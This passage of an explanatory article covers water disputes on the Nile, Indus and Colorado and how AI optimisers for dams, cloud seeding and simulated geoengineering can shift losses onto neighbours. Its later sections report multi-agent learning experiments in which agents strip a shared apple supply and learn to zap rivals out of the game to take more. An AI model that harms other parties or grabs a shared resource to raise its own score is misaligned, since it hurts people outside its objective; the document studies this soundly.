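| Normal year | 100 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 30 |
| Drought, A keeps its 30 units | 50 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 30 |
| Drought, A releases 20 of them | 50 | 34 | 34 | 68 | 10 |
| Normal year after that release | 100 | 39 | 39 | 78 | 30 |

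While the reservoir fills, B loses a total of 30 units of water, plus evaporation. After that, B loses only the 2 units a year that evaporate, but it gets less water in the wet season and more in the dry season. This helps farmers who irrigate in the dry months and harms those who plant on land soaked by the annual flood.

A's choice matters most in a drought. If A keeps its 30 units, B gets 48 that year and 98 the next. If A releases 20 and then refills, B gets 68 and then 78. The total is 146 either way, but B needs the water more in the drought. Under B's benefit formula from the first section, 12y − 0.05y², where y is the year's total, the early release raises B's benefit over the two years from 1,157 to 1,217. Two normal years would have been worth 1,392, so the release cuts B's loss from the drought by about a quarter, from 235 to 175.

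A generates a little less power because its reservoir is lower, and it takes a risk, since the next year may also be dry. An optimiser serving A alone would keep the 30 units.

### The Nile and the next long drought

The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam stands on the Blue Nile, close to Ethiopia's border with Sudan. It can hold about 74 billion cubic metres, roughly a year and a half of the Blue Nile's average flow. Ethiopia began filling it in July 2020 and inaugurated it in September 2025. Filling it in equal steps over five years would have held back about 30 per cent of the river's average annual flow each year.

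When Ethiopia began filling the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in July 2020, Sudan's irrigation ministry reported that the flow at its border station had fallen by 90 million cubic metres a day, and concluded that Ethiopia had closed the gates. Sudan couldn't tell from the gauge how long the drop would last. Egypt, farther downstream, has several years' storage of its own behind the High Aswan Dam. It got through the filling without the severe shortages it had feared, partly because the rains were good.

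Ethiopia regards the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam (GERD) as essential for its economy and for bringing electricity to more of its people, while Egypt fears for its food and energy supplies. allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026) describes a joint statement of November 2, 2026, in which Egypt and Sudan demanded a binding agreement on the dam's operation. The two governments called their water security "indivisible" and said Ethiopia was threatening it by running the dam without such an agreement. They also invoked older agreements on sharing the Nile.

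In an ordinary year, Ethiopia has to let the river through to generate power, so there is little conflict over the amount of water. Most disputes are about timing and trust. After floods in Sudan in autumn 2025, Egypt blamed sudden releases from Ethiopia's dam, while Ethiopia said the dam had made the flooding less severe. Sudan's dams are directly downstream of Ethiopia's, so a daily release schedule would help Sudan whichever government was right.

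A drought lasting several years would bring Ethiopia and Egypt into conflict over water. Ethiopia would want to keep its reservoir high, while Egypt would want it to release more. After the drought, they would have to agree on how fast Ethiopia could refill. Egypt could draw on the reservoir at Aswan, but only for a while. Ethiopia could also reduce Egypt's supply permanently by irrigating more land from the Blue Nile, whatever rules it followed at the power dam.

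Coordinated operation would mean setting the releases of the Ethiopian, Sudanese and Egyptian dams together. Osika and colleagues tested how well software can find such joint plans in their four-dam model of the Nile. The best method, which specialists had developed for managing water, found an average of 327 plans. Switching from any of these plans to another improved at least one of the four scores and worsened at least one other. The best of the three general learning algorithms found 41 plans and achieved 68 per cent of the specialist method's *hypervolume*, a measure of how good the plans are and how wide a range of compromises they cover.

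So the three countries would have many workable compromises to choose from, but would still have to decide which country should accept a lower score. Osika and colleagues compared search methods that all take every country's score into account. They did not compare joint operation with each country running its dams for itself, so their results can't be converted into water or money saved for Egypt. The reduction of a quarter in the example above comes from invented numbers and shouldn't be applied to the Nile either.

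Negotiations have not produced an agreement. In August, Massad Boulos, an adviser to President Trump, said that Washington was ready to help restart talks and provide technical support (allAfrica, *U.S. Signals Readiness to Resume GERD Mediation As Nile Dispute Persists*, 2026). In October, Egypt's water minister, Hani Sewilam, said that Cairo had exhausted all paths of negotiation (Egypt Independent, *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations*, 2026). Later that month, Ethiopia called for more regional cooperation over shared rivers, while Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, said that Egypt would accept no *fait accompli* that compromised its water security. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026), both governments spoke in favour of cooperation without changing their positions.

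allAfrica's *Egypt Reveals Somalia's Failed Mediation Effort in Dispute With Ethiopia* (2026) reports that Somalia's mediation proposal included access for Ethiopia, which has no coast, to a commercial port south of Mogadishu. This would have given the upstream country something it wanted, much as B could pay A to leave more water in the river. Egypt's foreign minister said that Ethiopia rejected the proposal.

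### The Indus after India suspended the treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the use of three eastern rivers and gave Pakistan most of the water in three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which pass through Indian-controlled territory first. India may build hydropower plants on the western rivers, but the treaty limits how much water they can store. It also requires each country to send the other regular records of river flows and reservoir operations.

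India suspended the treaty in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting the attackers, which Pakistan denied, and said the suspension would last until Pakistan credibly gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. India's terms had not changed by October 2026, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026).

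India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty has not given it much more water. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that India can use little more of the western rivers until it has reservoirs to store their water. A dam with almost no room for storage must soon release nearly all the water that flows in, whether or not the treaty is suspended.

Such a dam can still disturb the river for a few hours or days. Dunya News' *Indian water aggression as Chenab River flow drops by 53,000 cusecs* (2026) reported in August that the Chenab's flow at Marala, just inside Pakistan, had fallen by 53,000 cubic feet per second in one day. The Pakistani outlet blamed India for stopping the water at two dams, Salal and Baglihar. The drop is about 1,500 cubic metres per second, so keeping the flow that low would mean storing about 130 million cubic metres over a day and nearly 4 billion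 over a month. The monthly volume is far more than small power reservoirs can hold.

The reported drop is therefore plausible as a brief interruption, but not as the start of a permanent loss. The figure alone does not prove that India closed any gates, because the Chenab rises and falls quickly during the August monsoon, and a passing flood can look much like a dam filling when measured at Marala. Telling them apart would require records of the flow into and out of the Indian dams, the kind of data the treaty was meant to provide.

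Pakistan's Indus commissioner, Syed Muhammad Mehar Ali Shah, said in mid-2026 that he had written to his Indian counterpart four times since the suspension about fluctuations in the Chenab, according to Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026). Sherry Rehman, a Pakistani politician, goes much further in her Geo News opinion piece *India's hydro war on Pakistan* (2026), accusing India of waging war through dams, diversions and withheld data. For now, the charge about data is easier to support than the one about large diversions. Missing data can do harm even if India never operates a dam gate, because Pakistani canal managers can't tell whether a low reading will last for an afternoon or for the rest of the planting season.

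For now, the dispute is mainly about timing and trust, but it could become one about the volume of water. In *India's Chenab Push Explained* (2026), Vatsa reports that India has sped up projects in the Chenab basin since suspending the treaty. One scheme under discussion is a tunnel linking the Chenab to the Beas, an eastern river. Unlike a power dam, such a tunnel would permanently remove water from the Chenab. But Vatsa writes in *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) that large-scale storage or diversion is still years away and that the legal dispute continues.

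### The Colorado and a promise the river can't keep

The US government publishes reservoir levels and two-year forecasts for the Colorado, yet the states still can't agree on how to share the water. Better data would help India and Pakistan, but the Colorado states already know roughly how much water they have, which is less than their predecessors promised one another.

Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming make up the Upper Basin of the Colorado River, and Arizona, California and Nevada make up the Lower Basin. The 1922 Colorado River Compact granted each basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year, on the assumption that the river carried an average of 18 million, according to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million.

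Hydrologists usually estimate the Colorado River's *natural flow* at Lees Ferry, just below the dam that forms Lake Powell. Natural flow is the amount of water that would pass a given point if nobody upstream had used or stored any. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) reports that natural flow this century has been 21 per cent below the twentieth-century average. Over the past seven years it has been 32 per cent below, at 10.3 million acre-feet a year, compared with the 16.5 million promised.

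The Upper Basin has never used its full share, so actual use exceeds supply by less than those figures suggest. Water stored in earlier years has covered the difference. The river's reservoirs were almost full in 1999, but by March 2023 the two largest, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, held only 27 per cent of what they held in 1999 (Castle, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Colorado River Basin Storage Continues Slide Toward System Crash*). After wet years refilled them a little, dry years took them lower.

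Castle and colleagues used a mass balance to calculate the effect of another dry year, counting only water that operators could release without drawing the reservoirs below protected levels. At the end of September 2026, Lake Powell is forecast to hold 4.77 million acre-feet above its lowest outlets but only 0.54 million above its protected level. Lake Mead would have 3.63 million available and Flaming Gorge, a reservoir farther upstream, would have 2.05 million, bringing the total available to 6.22 million.

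Castle and colleagues then assumed that the natural flow at Lees Ferry would be the same as in 2025, about 8.5 million acre-feet, and that each basin would use as little water as in its most frugal recent year. Use and evaporation would still exceed supply by 2.59 million acre-feet. The three reservoirs would be left with 3.63 million acre-feet, and a second such year would leave about 1 million acre-feet. After that, the dams could release little more than flowed in. They expect that cities could mostly turn to other sources, but that farms would be hit hard.

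Operators have moved water between reservoirs to gain time. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, cut Lake Powell's release for the 2026 water year from 7.48 million acre-feet to 6 million, and planned to send a million acre-feet down from Flaming Gorge by April 2027. The cut keeps 1.48 million acre-feet in Powell that would otherwise have gone to Lake Mead. Flaming Gorge can provide its water only once, because refilling it would take water that would otherwise reach Powell. As in the small example, releasing stored water can ease one bad year but doesn't increase the river's total supply.

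The Upper Basin states argue that a poor snowpack already forces shortages on their users, and that the two big reservoirs should be operated according to the river's supply rather than downstream demand. They have reason to worry, because the compact forbids them to deplete the flow at Lees Ferry below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years, an average of 7.5 million a year. If that much went downstream from a river carrying 10.3 million a year, only 2.8 million would be left for the Upper Basin. A fixed promise to downstream users can therefore put most of a shortage on upstream users.

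The Lower Basin states want all seven Colorado River states to cut their water use. JB Hamby, California's river commissioner, said they would allow the Upper Basin some flexibility but that three states would not do "all the lifting for all seven" (Wallace, 2026, *New Colorado River rules require Lower Basin cutbacks*). Nevada points out that it has cut its use of the river by more than 40 per cent since 2002, while the Las Vegas Valley has gained about 875,000 residents.

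Both sides had a deadline because the 2007 rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead, and the 2019 drought plans, expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* describes how the agency began work on replacements in June 2023 and evaluated six alternatives without reaching consensus. On August 21, 2026, the federal government issued a framework for the next ten years and detailed rules for the first two.

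The two-year rules require the Lower Basin to use 1.25 million acre-feet less each year. Under a proposed agreement among its three states, Arizona would cut its use by 760,000 acre-feet, California by 440,000 and Nevada by 50,000. The federal plan requires no comparable cuts from the Upper Basin. Even the full 1.25 million is less than half of the dry-year gap that Castle and colleagues calculated. Their figures may already include some of the cuts, since they assumed very low use.

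Most of this is a real conflict over water, because no release schedule can supply millions of acre-feet that the river doesn't carry. The distrust is about who must make the permanent cuts. Nevada sued to overturn the ten-year framework, under which it says it could eventually lose 71 per cent of its entitlement. Arizona joined the case in October (Heath 2026, *'Drawing a line in the sand'*), although its water director had welcomed the two-year rules in August as a way to avoid long litigation.

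## How an AI system optimises one region

In the river disputes above, people decide how much water to release, even where software advises them. A system that works out the release itself, or plans a seeding flight, needs observations of the river or sky, a model that predicts the result of each choice, an objective that scores the predicted results, and a search method that looks for the choice with the best score. It also needs an *actuator*, something that carries out the choice, such as a dam gate, an aircraft or a sprayer.

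Any of these parts can leave out the neighbour. Even if a designer adds the neighbour's losses to the objective, the system may have no gauges across the border to measure them, or its model may stop at the border.

### From the gauge to the gate

Suppose region A in the river example installs such a system. Its gauges measure the 100 units flowing in and the moisture in A's fields. If B sends no readings, the software has no data on how full B's reservoirs are, so anyone who wanted it to account for B's losses would have to supply a guess.

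The model may be physical, like the mass balance in the last section, or learned from past records. If it covers only A's territory, it does not track water or air after it leaves. This happened with some of the altered air in the Idaho seeding simulations.

Many search methods use a *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes as the choice changes. If the objective covers only A, the gradient is 10 − 0.1x, where x is the amount of water A takes. At an even split, x is 50 and the gradient is 5, so taking more raises the score. If the software moves two units for each point of gradient, it raises x from 50 to 60, then 68, then about 74, and eventually approaches 100. If the objective covers both regions, the gradient is 8 − 0.2x, and the same procedure lowers x from 50 to 46, then 43.6, and eventually settles at 40.

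Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so it doesn't need a formula for the gradient. The software tries taking 60 units and receives a reward of 420, tries 80 and receives 480, and eventually learns to take everything.

Both methods evaluate outcomes only over a limited period. If the software scores the next seven days and the water takes ten days to reach B, then B's loss falls outside the scored period and isn't counted, even if the objective includes losses to B.

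The actuator, such as a dam, limits what the system can do about a loss it has correctly predicted. If the lowest outlet in A's dam is high up, A can't send B any water once the reservoir falls below it, whatever the software recommends.

### Moving a storm off the target

In two experiments from 2026, researchers ran such a search on the weather and the climate, entirely in simulation. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) looked for changes to the atmosphere that would weaken extreme rain over a chosen region. They used GenCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind that was trained on past weather and can forecast the whole globe quickly.

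GenCast makes each 12-hour forecast by starting from random noise and refining it in 20 steps. At each step except the last, Ueyama and colleagues ran the unfinished forecast forward another 12 hours and calculated how small changes to it would affect the rain over the target. They then nudged the unfinished forecast in the direction that reduced the rain. A setting called the *guidance scale* controlled the size of the nudge.

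The proposed intervention is the difference between the nudged forecast and the ordinary one, a pattern of changes in wind and temperature that somebody would have to create 12 hours from now. The delay is deliberate because any real operation would need time to prepare. Finding one pattern took 8.4 seconds.

The software tried to minimise this quantity:

loss = (sum of the forecast rain at every grid point in the target) ÷ (number of grid points in the target)

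The formula includes no points outside the target, so moving a millimetre of rain into the next valley improves the score exactly as much as getting rid of it altogether.

Ueyama and colleagues tested the method on 219 events, which were all the cases of extreme rain over land in 2022 that met their threshold and that GenCast could forecast. The threshold was about 67 mm above normal in 12 hours, if their figures are in metres, the usual unit for this kind of data. Each target reached two degrees of latitude and longitude in every direction from the place with the extreme rain, or about 220 km to the north and south. On the same assumption about units, these are the main results:

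| Guidance scale | Rain removed from the target | Extreme points brought below the threshold | Average change elsewhere | Root-mean-square change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% | 78% | 0.003 mm | 0.09 mm |
| 2,500 | 54% | 94% | 0.005 mm | 0.18 mm |
| 5,000 | 72% | 99.7% | 0.008 mm | 0.26 mm |
| 7,500 | 80% | 100% | 0.008 mm | 0.31 mm |
| 10,000 | 85% | 100% | 0.010 mm | 0.34 mm |
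| Adversarial attack, for comparison | 95% | 100% | 0.435 mm | 1.60 mm |

The last row shows results from a method that other researchers designed to fool weather models with small changes to their input. It removed the most rain, but in some cases, including one in India and one in Mozambique, the rain vanished from the forecast without appearing anywhere else. Ueyama and colleagues consider that unrealistic. With their own method, rain fell in neighbouring regions instead, which they call a reasonable physical consequence. The software had changed only wind and temperature, so the moisture was presumably still in the air and fell elsewhere.

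A reader who looked only at the table could easily miss large changes near the target, because the average change of 0.01 mm is taken over the entire globe outside the target. At this resolution the globe has about 65,000 grid points, and only 56 of them lie within two points of the target's edge. If each of those 56 points got an extra 12 mm and nothing changed anywhere else, the average would still be only 0.01 mm.

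The last two columns together suggest that something like this happened. The root-mean-square figure is based on the square of each change, so a few large changes raise it much more than many small ones do. If every affected point had changed by the same amount, the figures for the strongest guidance would mean about 60 points changed by about 11 mm each. This estimate is rough because the real changes were unequal and the figures combine 219 events. Neither column shows whether rain increased or decreased.

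Ueyama and colleagues also checked whether extreme rain outside the target stayed in roughly the same places. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their method scored about 0.96 or higher. But the check counts only points above the threshold for extreme rain, so a town whose rainfall rose from 20 mm to 50 mm would not affect the score.

The results include maps of the diverted rain but not how much the neighbours received, so they don't give a spillover coefficient. They also don't show that the neighbours would be worse off. Extra rain over the sea harms nobody, and over dry farmland it may be welcome. Flood damage also tends to rise faster than rainfall, so spreading one dangerous storm over several regions could reduce the total damage. Optimising for all of those regions might therefore lead to the same intervention, but the target-only formula would favour it even if the rain moved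 from empty hills onto a city.

Nobody knows whether the real atmosphere would respond as GenCast predicts. When Ueyama and colleagues fed their strongest interventions into GraphCast, another AI weather model, rain over the target fell by 56 per cent instead of 85, and some of the rain again moved to the surroundings. They have not repeated the test in a conventional model that calculates the weather from physical equations. No existing machine can produce the wind and temperature changes. The researchers imagine placing the equipment over sparsely populated ocean, but their software so far has little control over where the changes must occur.

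### Cooling the land on average

Ueyama and colleagues left the neighbours out of their formula. A formula that includes everyone can still obscure one region's loss by averaging it with the others' results. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) found this in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* when they gave the same software two different objectives.

Researchers took a simulated atmosphere called JAX-GCM, made the sea surface 4°C warmer everywhere, and used software to search for a pattern of ocean cooling that would bring temperatures on land back to normal. The software could cool five bands of ocean, centred on the equator and on 20 and 45 degrees north and south, and it set a new cooling strength for each band every eight days. JAX-GCM is *differentiable*, which means a computer can work backwards through its calculations to find how a change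 in each band would affect temperatures on land.

Leaving out some details, the objective was:

loss = (average temperature error over land)² + β × (variance of the error over land) + penalties for strong or abruptly changing cooling

Variance measures how much the error differs from place to place. Dubey and colleagues set β to zero in their land-mean objective, so only the average error counts, and to 0.5 in their pattern objective. Suppose half the land is 2°C too warm and the other half is 2°C too cold. The average error is zero and the variance is 4, so before the penalties the pattern loss is 2, but the land-mean loss is 0, the same as if every place were at its target temperature.

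Judged by average land temperature, the two objectives performed almost equally well. The land-mean objective removed 93.2 per cent of the warming on land and the pattern objective 92.3 per cent. But they cooled different parts of the ocean:

| Ocean band | Cooling under the land-mean objective | Cooling under the pattern objective |
|---|---|---|
| 45° north | 3.7°C | 5.4°C |
| 20° north | 3.6°C | 3.6°C |
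| Equator | 4.4°C | 3.2°C |
| 20° south | 2.6°C | 3.3°C |
| 45° south | 1.6°C | 3.8°C |

Neither objective included rainfall. Without intervention, the warmer ocean brought too much rain to the tropics. The land-mean objective replaced that excess with an equatorial shortage of about the same size. The pattern objective left an error in equatorial rainfall that was almost ten times smaller.

The penalty on strong cooling helps to explain the difference, because it favours cooling wherever each degree lowers the land average most. The equatorial band affects more ocean than any other, nearly 17 per cent of the Earth's surface compared with about 8 per cent for the band at 45° north. But it lies beneath the belt of rising air that produces much of the tropics' rain, and Dubey and colleagues think strong cooling there weakened the rising air and dried the belt.

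The pattern objective adds a penalty for every place left too warm or too cold, so the software spread the cooling more evenly, which took about 10 per cent more cooling. Rainfall then largely recovered, apparently because a climate with nearly the right temperature pattern also has nearly the right circulation.

Dubey and colleagues also tried cooling all five bands by the same amount. This reduced the place-by-place mean-square error in land temperature by a factor of 20.8. Optimising the pattern objective reduced it by a factor of 27.4 with the same overall amount of cooling. Optimising the land-mean objective used less cooling and reduced the error by a factor of only 11.9, so it left the map of temperatures further from normal than uniform cooling, which involved no optimisation.

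Rainfall also recovered less completely than it appears to when averaged by latitude. On the map of land areas, the pattern objective cut the mean-square rainfall error by a factor of about 10, leaving the typical error at roughly a third of its original size. When Dubey and colleagues applied the same cooling in two other models, LUCIE and NeuralGCM, 70 to 75 per cent of the typical rainfall error remained. LUCIE, which learned entirely from data, may be unreliable for such a warm world. Its land warmed by only 1.8°C when the ocean warmed by 4°C, while the land in each of the other two models warmed by almost 4°C.

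The results also depended on how many bands of ocean the software could cool. With three instead of five, it still removed about three quarters of the warming on land, but rainfall patterns were no closer to normal than if it had done nothing. A system can't correct local errors if its equipment is too crude, even when its objective penalises them.

The search also had a short horizon, because small differences in a simulated atmosphere grow so fast that the gradients were reliable for about two weeks and nearly useless after four. Dubey and colleagues therefore planned eight days at a time, and the result held up over years because air over land responds quickly to the temperature of the sea. An effect that took months to reach a neighbour, such as a falling water table, would not have shown up in an eight-day gradient.

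They describe this work as a demonstration of an algorithm, and it is far from a plan anyone could carry out. They changed the sea's temperature directly in their model, without simulating the sprayed particles that would have to reflect the sunlight or letting the ocean respond. They cite earlier simulations of particles high in the atmosphere, in which aiming for a few broad temperature targets did not restore rainfall until the researchers added rainfall to the objective.

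Dubey and colleagues suggest that future objectives could cover only specific areas of land. If a country chose its own territory, the method would optimise the climate for that region alone. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold had already warned in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) that China, Russia or the United States could fix its own climate and disrupt the monsoon over India as a side effect.

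One early paper proposed training software to control the spraying of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Once per simulated year, the software would set how much to spray in each of 73 bands of latitude. With ten possible amounts per band, there are 10⁷³ combinations, far too many to try one by one. The chosen climate model also needed about 15 hours of computing for each simulated year, so the plan was to train the software on a fast AI imitation of the model.

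Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed basing the software's reward on the place on Earth whose rain and temperature had moved furthest from their pre-industrial averages, so the software could not offset damage in India with improvements elsewhere. But the operator chooses which places the formula compares. If they were all in one country, the software would protect the worst-off part of that country and ignore damage elsewhere. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold did not report training such a system. Researchers have since tried reinforcement learning on simulated solar geoengineering, but the systems that operators use for real weather and water are much simpler.

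### Choosing clouds in Japan, the Emirates and China

Japan's Moonshot research programme, which paid for the GenCast experiment, also supports real flights. It is looking for ways to weaken extreme rain by 2050, possibly by seeding clouds over the sea before their moisture reaches land. *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations* (Kotsuki, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 test of a system for guiding an aircraft to suitable clouds over Toyama Bay, on Japan's western coast.

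A satellite sent infrared images every two and a half minutes, which took five to ten minutes to reach the team on the ground. Software used fixed rules, not a learned model, to mark clouds according to how cold their tops were, whether they were cooling, and whether they were thick enough. People then checked the marked clouds against radar, considered whether the aircraft could reach them in time, and told the crew by satellite phone where to go.

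On January 13 the system identified a growing cloud that would last only about 20 minutes. The team called the aircraft at about 11:05, seeding began just after 11:15, and by 11:25 the cloud had nearly gone. Kotsuki and colleagues attribute its disappearance to natural causes, because the crew released too little dry ice to have had a noticeable effect. They demonstrated, however, that a team can find and reach such a cloud in time.

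The software had no rules about the places downwind. The researchers dealt with possible effects on those places before the flights by choosing a bay where the wind would carry any effects mainly over the sea, limiting the dry ice to 30 kg, simulating the likely impact, and holding two public briefings. Such precautions can protect neighbours that the software does not account for, as long as the people in charge keep making those decisions. Kotsuki and colleagues want to add AI forecasts of cloud movement and test larger amounts of seeding material.

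The United Arab Emirates has gone further in using AI, though public accounts do not make clear exactly what the AI does. In November 2024, Khaleej Times' *More rains in UAE* (2024) reported that officials at the National Centre of Meteorology called AI crucial to planning seeding operations, with algorithms that predict the best times and places. Three months later, The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cloud seeding offers hope for ending drought in UAE* (2025) quoted Luca Delle Monache, whose group at the University of California San Diego developed the programme's tool for spotting seedable clouds. He described AI-driven seeding as in its final stages, which suggests it was not yet complete.

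The tool uses conventional weather forecasts as well as satellite and radar data, according to CW3E's own page, *UAE Research Program for Rain Enhancement Science*. Vasundharadevi wrote in November 2026 that much of the Emirati programme's research is now used in daily operations, but did not say whether pilots follow this tool. It seems safe to conclude that AI advises the people who plan the flights, but not that it decides when the planes take off.

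The Week's *How AI is transforming the UAE's clouds* (2026) reported in January that the UAE's weather centre is seeking AI for every stage of cloud seeding, from modelling the atmosphere to making operational decisions. Two of the three research grants announced that month went to AI projects. The next round of funding covers fleets of drones that would identify clouds and seed them on their own.

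A tool that ranks clouds by how well they would respond to seeding does not predict where their rain would otherwise have fallen. Predicting that would require a second forecast, of the same cloud left unseeded, and measurements in the countries downwind. Even forecasting a cloud's response to seeding is hard. Marouane Temimi, a researcher at Stevens Institute of Technology, told The Express Tribune that AI was "not a silver bullet" and that the data still needed work. Measurements of what a cloud contains are scarce because the instruments are expensive.

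*Application Progress in Artificial Intelligence for Weather Modification in China* (Jing, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists correcting cloud and rain forecasts and estimating the effect of seeding among the main uses of AI in the field. Several of the researchers work at the national weather service's weather modification centre. A system that estimates the effect of seeding could help a neighbour as much as an operator, but only if it covers the land downwind. If it compares rainfall only inside the target area, it will help the operator produce more rain there without showing whether the neighbour's rainfall changed.

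### One manager for four dams

Dam operators already have software that can handle several competing interests. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which Osika and colleagues tested on their four-dam model of the Nile, scores each interest separately and produces a set of plans for people to choose from. In that model, the software observes only the amount of water behind each dam and the time of year.

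A neighbour can lose out even when the objective includes its interests, because the search may miss the plans that would suit it best. The best of the three learning algorithms found far fewer plans than the specialist water-management method, with wide gaps between those plans. Another algorithm found 51 plans but reached only 10 per cent of the specialist method's hypervolume, a measure of the quality and spread of a set of plans, because its plans clustered in a narrow part of the range.

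Officials choosing from that second list would see 51 options and might reasonably think they had a wide choice. If the missing plans kept Egypt's fields irrigated while only slightly reducing Ethiopia's hydropower, the officials would not know those plans existed. Running a second search method on the same model would help to reveal such gaps.

Osika and colleagues developed their model to test learning algorithms, and it does not control any real dam. The model also has a single manager, which the Nile does not. Separate systems for Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt would each have to learn while the other two changed the river.

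## What learning agents do to a shared resource

Researchers have mostly used computer games to study AI systems that learn alongside one another. In these games, several learning programs, or *agents*, collect apples, fish or water from a shared supply. When each agent learns only to increase its own reward, the group often ruins the supply. Only some of these findings apply to rivers, because nearly all agents in the games can reach the same resource. A downstream region can't reach water that stays upstream.

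### Learning while others learn

In *independent learning*, each agent learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Perolat and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, used a method called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward from each action it could take. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it chose towards this target:

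target = reward just received + 0.99 × highest estimate for the next step

A trained agent usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it acts at random, which lets it discover better choices. The share of random actions fell from 100 to 10 per cent during training.

Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of leading to each result. This stops being true when other agents are learning too. In the two-region river, suppose B's software decides how much land to plant each season. While A takes 40 units and leaves 60, B earns the most by planting enough land to use all 60. If A's software then learns to take 80, the same decision leaves two thirds of B's crop without water. B's software will eventually adjust, but by then A may be taking a different amount.

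A does not have this problem, because nothing B learns affects A's reward. In most of the games below, every agent's choices affect every other agent.

### The commons game

Perolat and colleagues placed agents on a grid with patches of apples and rewarded them for each apple they collected. An agent could see 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At each step it could move, turn, stand still or fire a beam. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and then the game reset.

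Apples grew back faster when there were more apples within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Picking an apple therefore slows the regrowth around it, and picking the last one in a patch leaves the patch bare until the next episode.

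An agent hit by the beam disappeared from the game for 25 steps. The hit did not directly change either agent's reward, but the agent that disappeared could not collect apples while it was gone, and the one that fired lost time chasing and aiming.

Individual rewards don't reveal what is happening to the whole group, so the researchers used four other measures. In these formulas, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps, Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i, and tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collected its apples:

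efficiency = ΣRᵢ ÷ T

equality = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ÷ (2N × ΣRᵢ)

sustainability = Σtᵢ ÷ N

peace = (N × T − total steps that agents spent out of the game) ÷ T

The researchers averaged each measure over many episodes. Equality is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and 1/N if one of N agents collects everything. Sustainability is about 500 if agents collect apples steadily throughout a 1,000-step episode, and much lower if they strip the map early. Peace is the average number of agents in play.

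Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents began by wandering at random, then learned to head for the densest patches. Firing the beam brought them no benefit, and they soon learned not to use it.

After that, the agents became so good at harvesting apples that the patches could not recover. At the worst point, the apples were gone about 500 steps into an episode, and the group collected less than half as many as it had when the agents moved at random.

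Harvests began to recover around episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, agents learned that removing a rival left more for them, and over time they did so even when apples were more plentiful. With some agents always out of the game, fewer were picking and the patches survived. Keeping them out took a lot of fighting. It would take 240 hits, for example, to keep six agents out for an entire episode. Efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace kept falling.

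*Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a version of the same game, attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. Two other experiments by Perolat and colleagues support this. When they disabled the beam, agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. But an agent alone on a small map learned to harvest almost as well as possible without exhausting the supply. The same learning method could produce restraint when the agent that held back got all the benefit.

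### Territories and unequal shares

The researchers then gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over part of the map, drove the others out and kept enough apples there for them to grow back well. It moved less than the other agents and collected more. The other eleven generally stripped the rest, which was most of the map.

In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, but walls divided the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, an agent could easily keep others out, and the rewards became much less equal. The first agent to learn this could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if all the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region had denser apples, which grew back faster. Adding entrances or removing the walls eliminated the advantage of learning first.

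Perolat and colleagues also mixed agents that used the beam with agents that did not. Late in training, an agent always got a higher reward by using the beam, however many others used it. The only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, was for all of them to use it. But the average reward was highest when seven agents did not use it.

### Later versions of the game

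Newer experiments have reproduced the collapse more reliably than the recovery. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained agents with a different algorithm on three versions of the apple game. They compared agents that received only their own rewards with agents that shared a common reward:

| Map | Return with own rewards | Return with a common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 |
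| Two rooms, one entrance each | 71 | 338 |
| Two rooms, two entrances each | 69 | 342 |

Agents rewarded individually left fewer than two apples on the map on average, while agents with a common reward left about 18 to 24. The individually rewarded agents had poor harvests even though they could defend the rooms with a beam. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues had all agents share one neural network in the main training runs, which may have made it harder for a single agent to become a guard.

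On the open map, one greedy agent could severely harm the others by picking the last apple in each patch. On the map with two rooms, doing that much damage took more than one greedy agent, because an agent that had stripped one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

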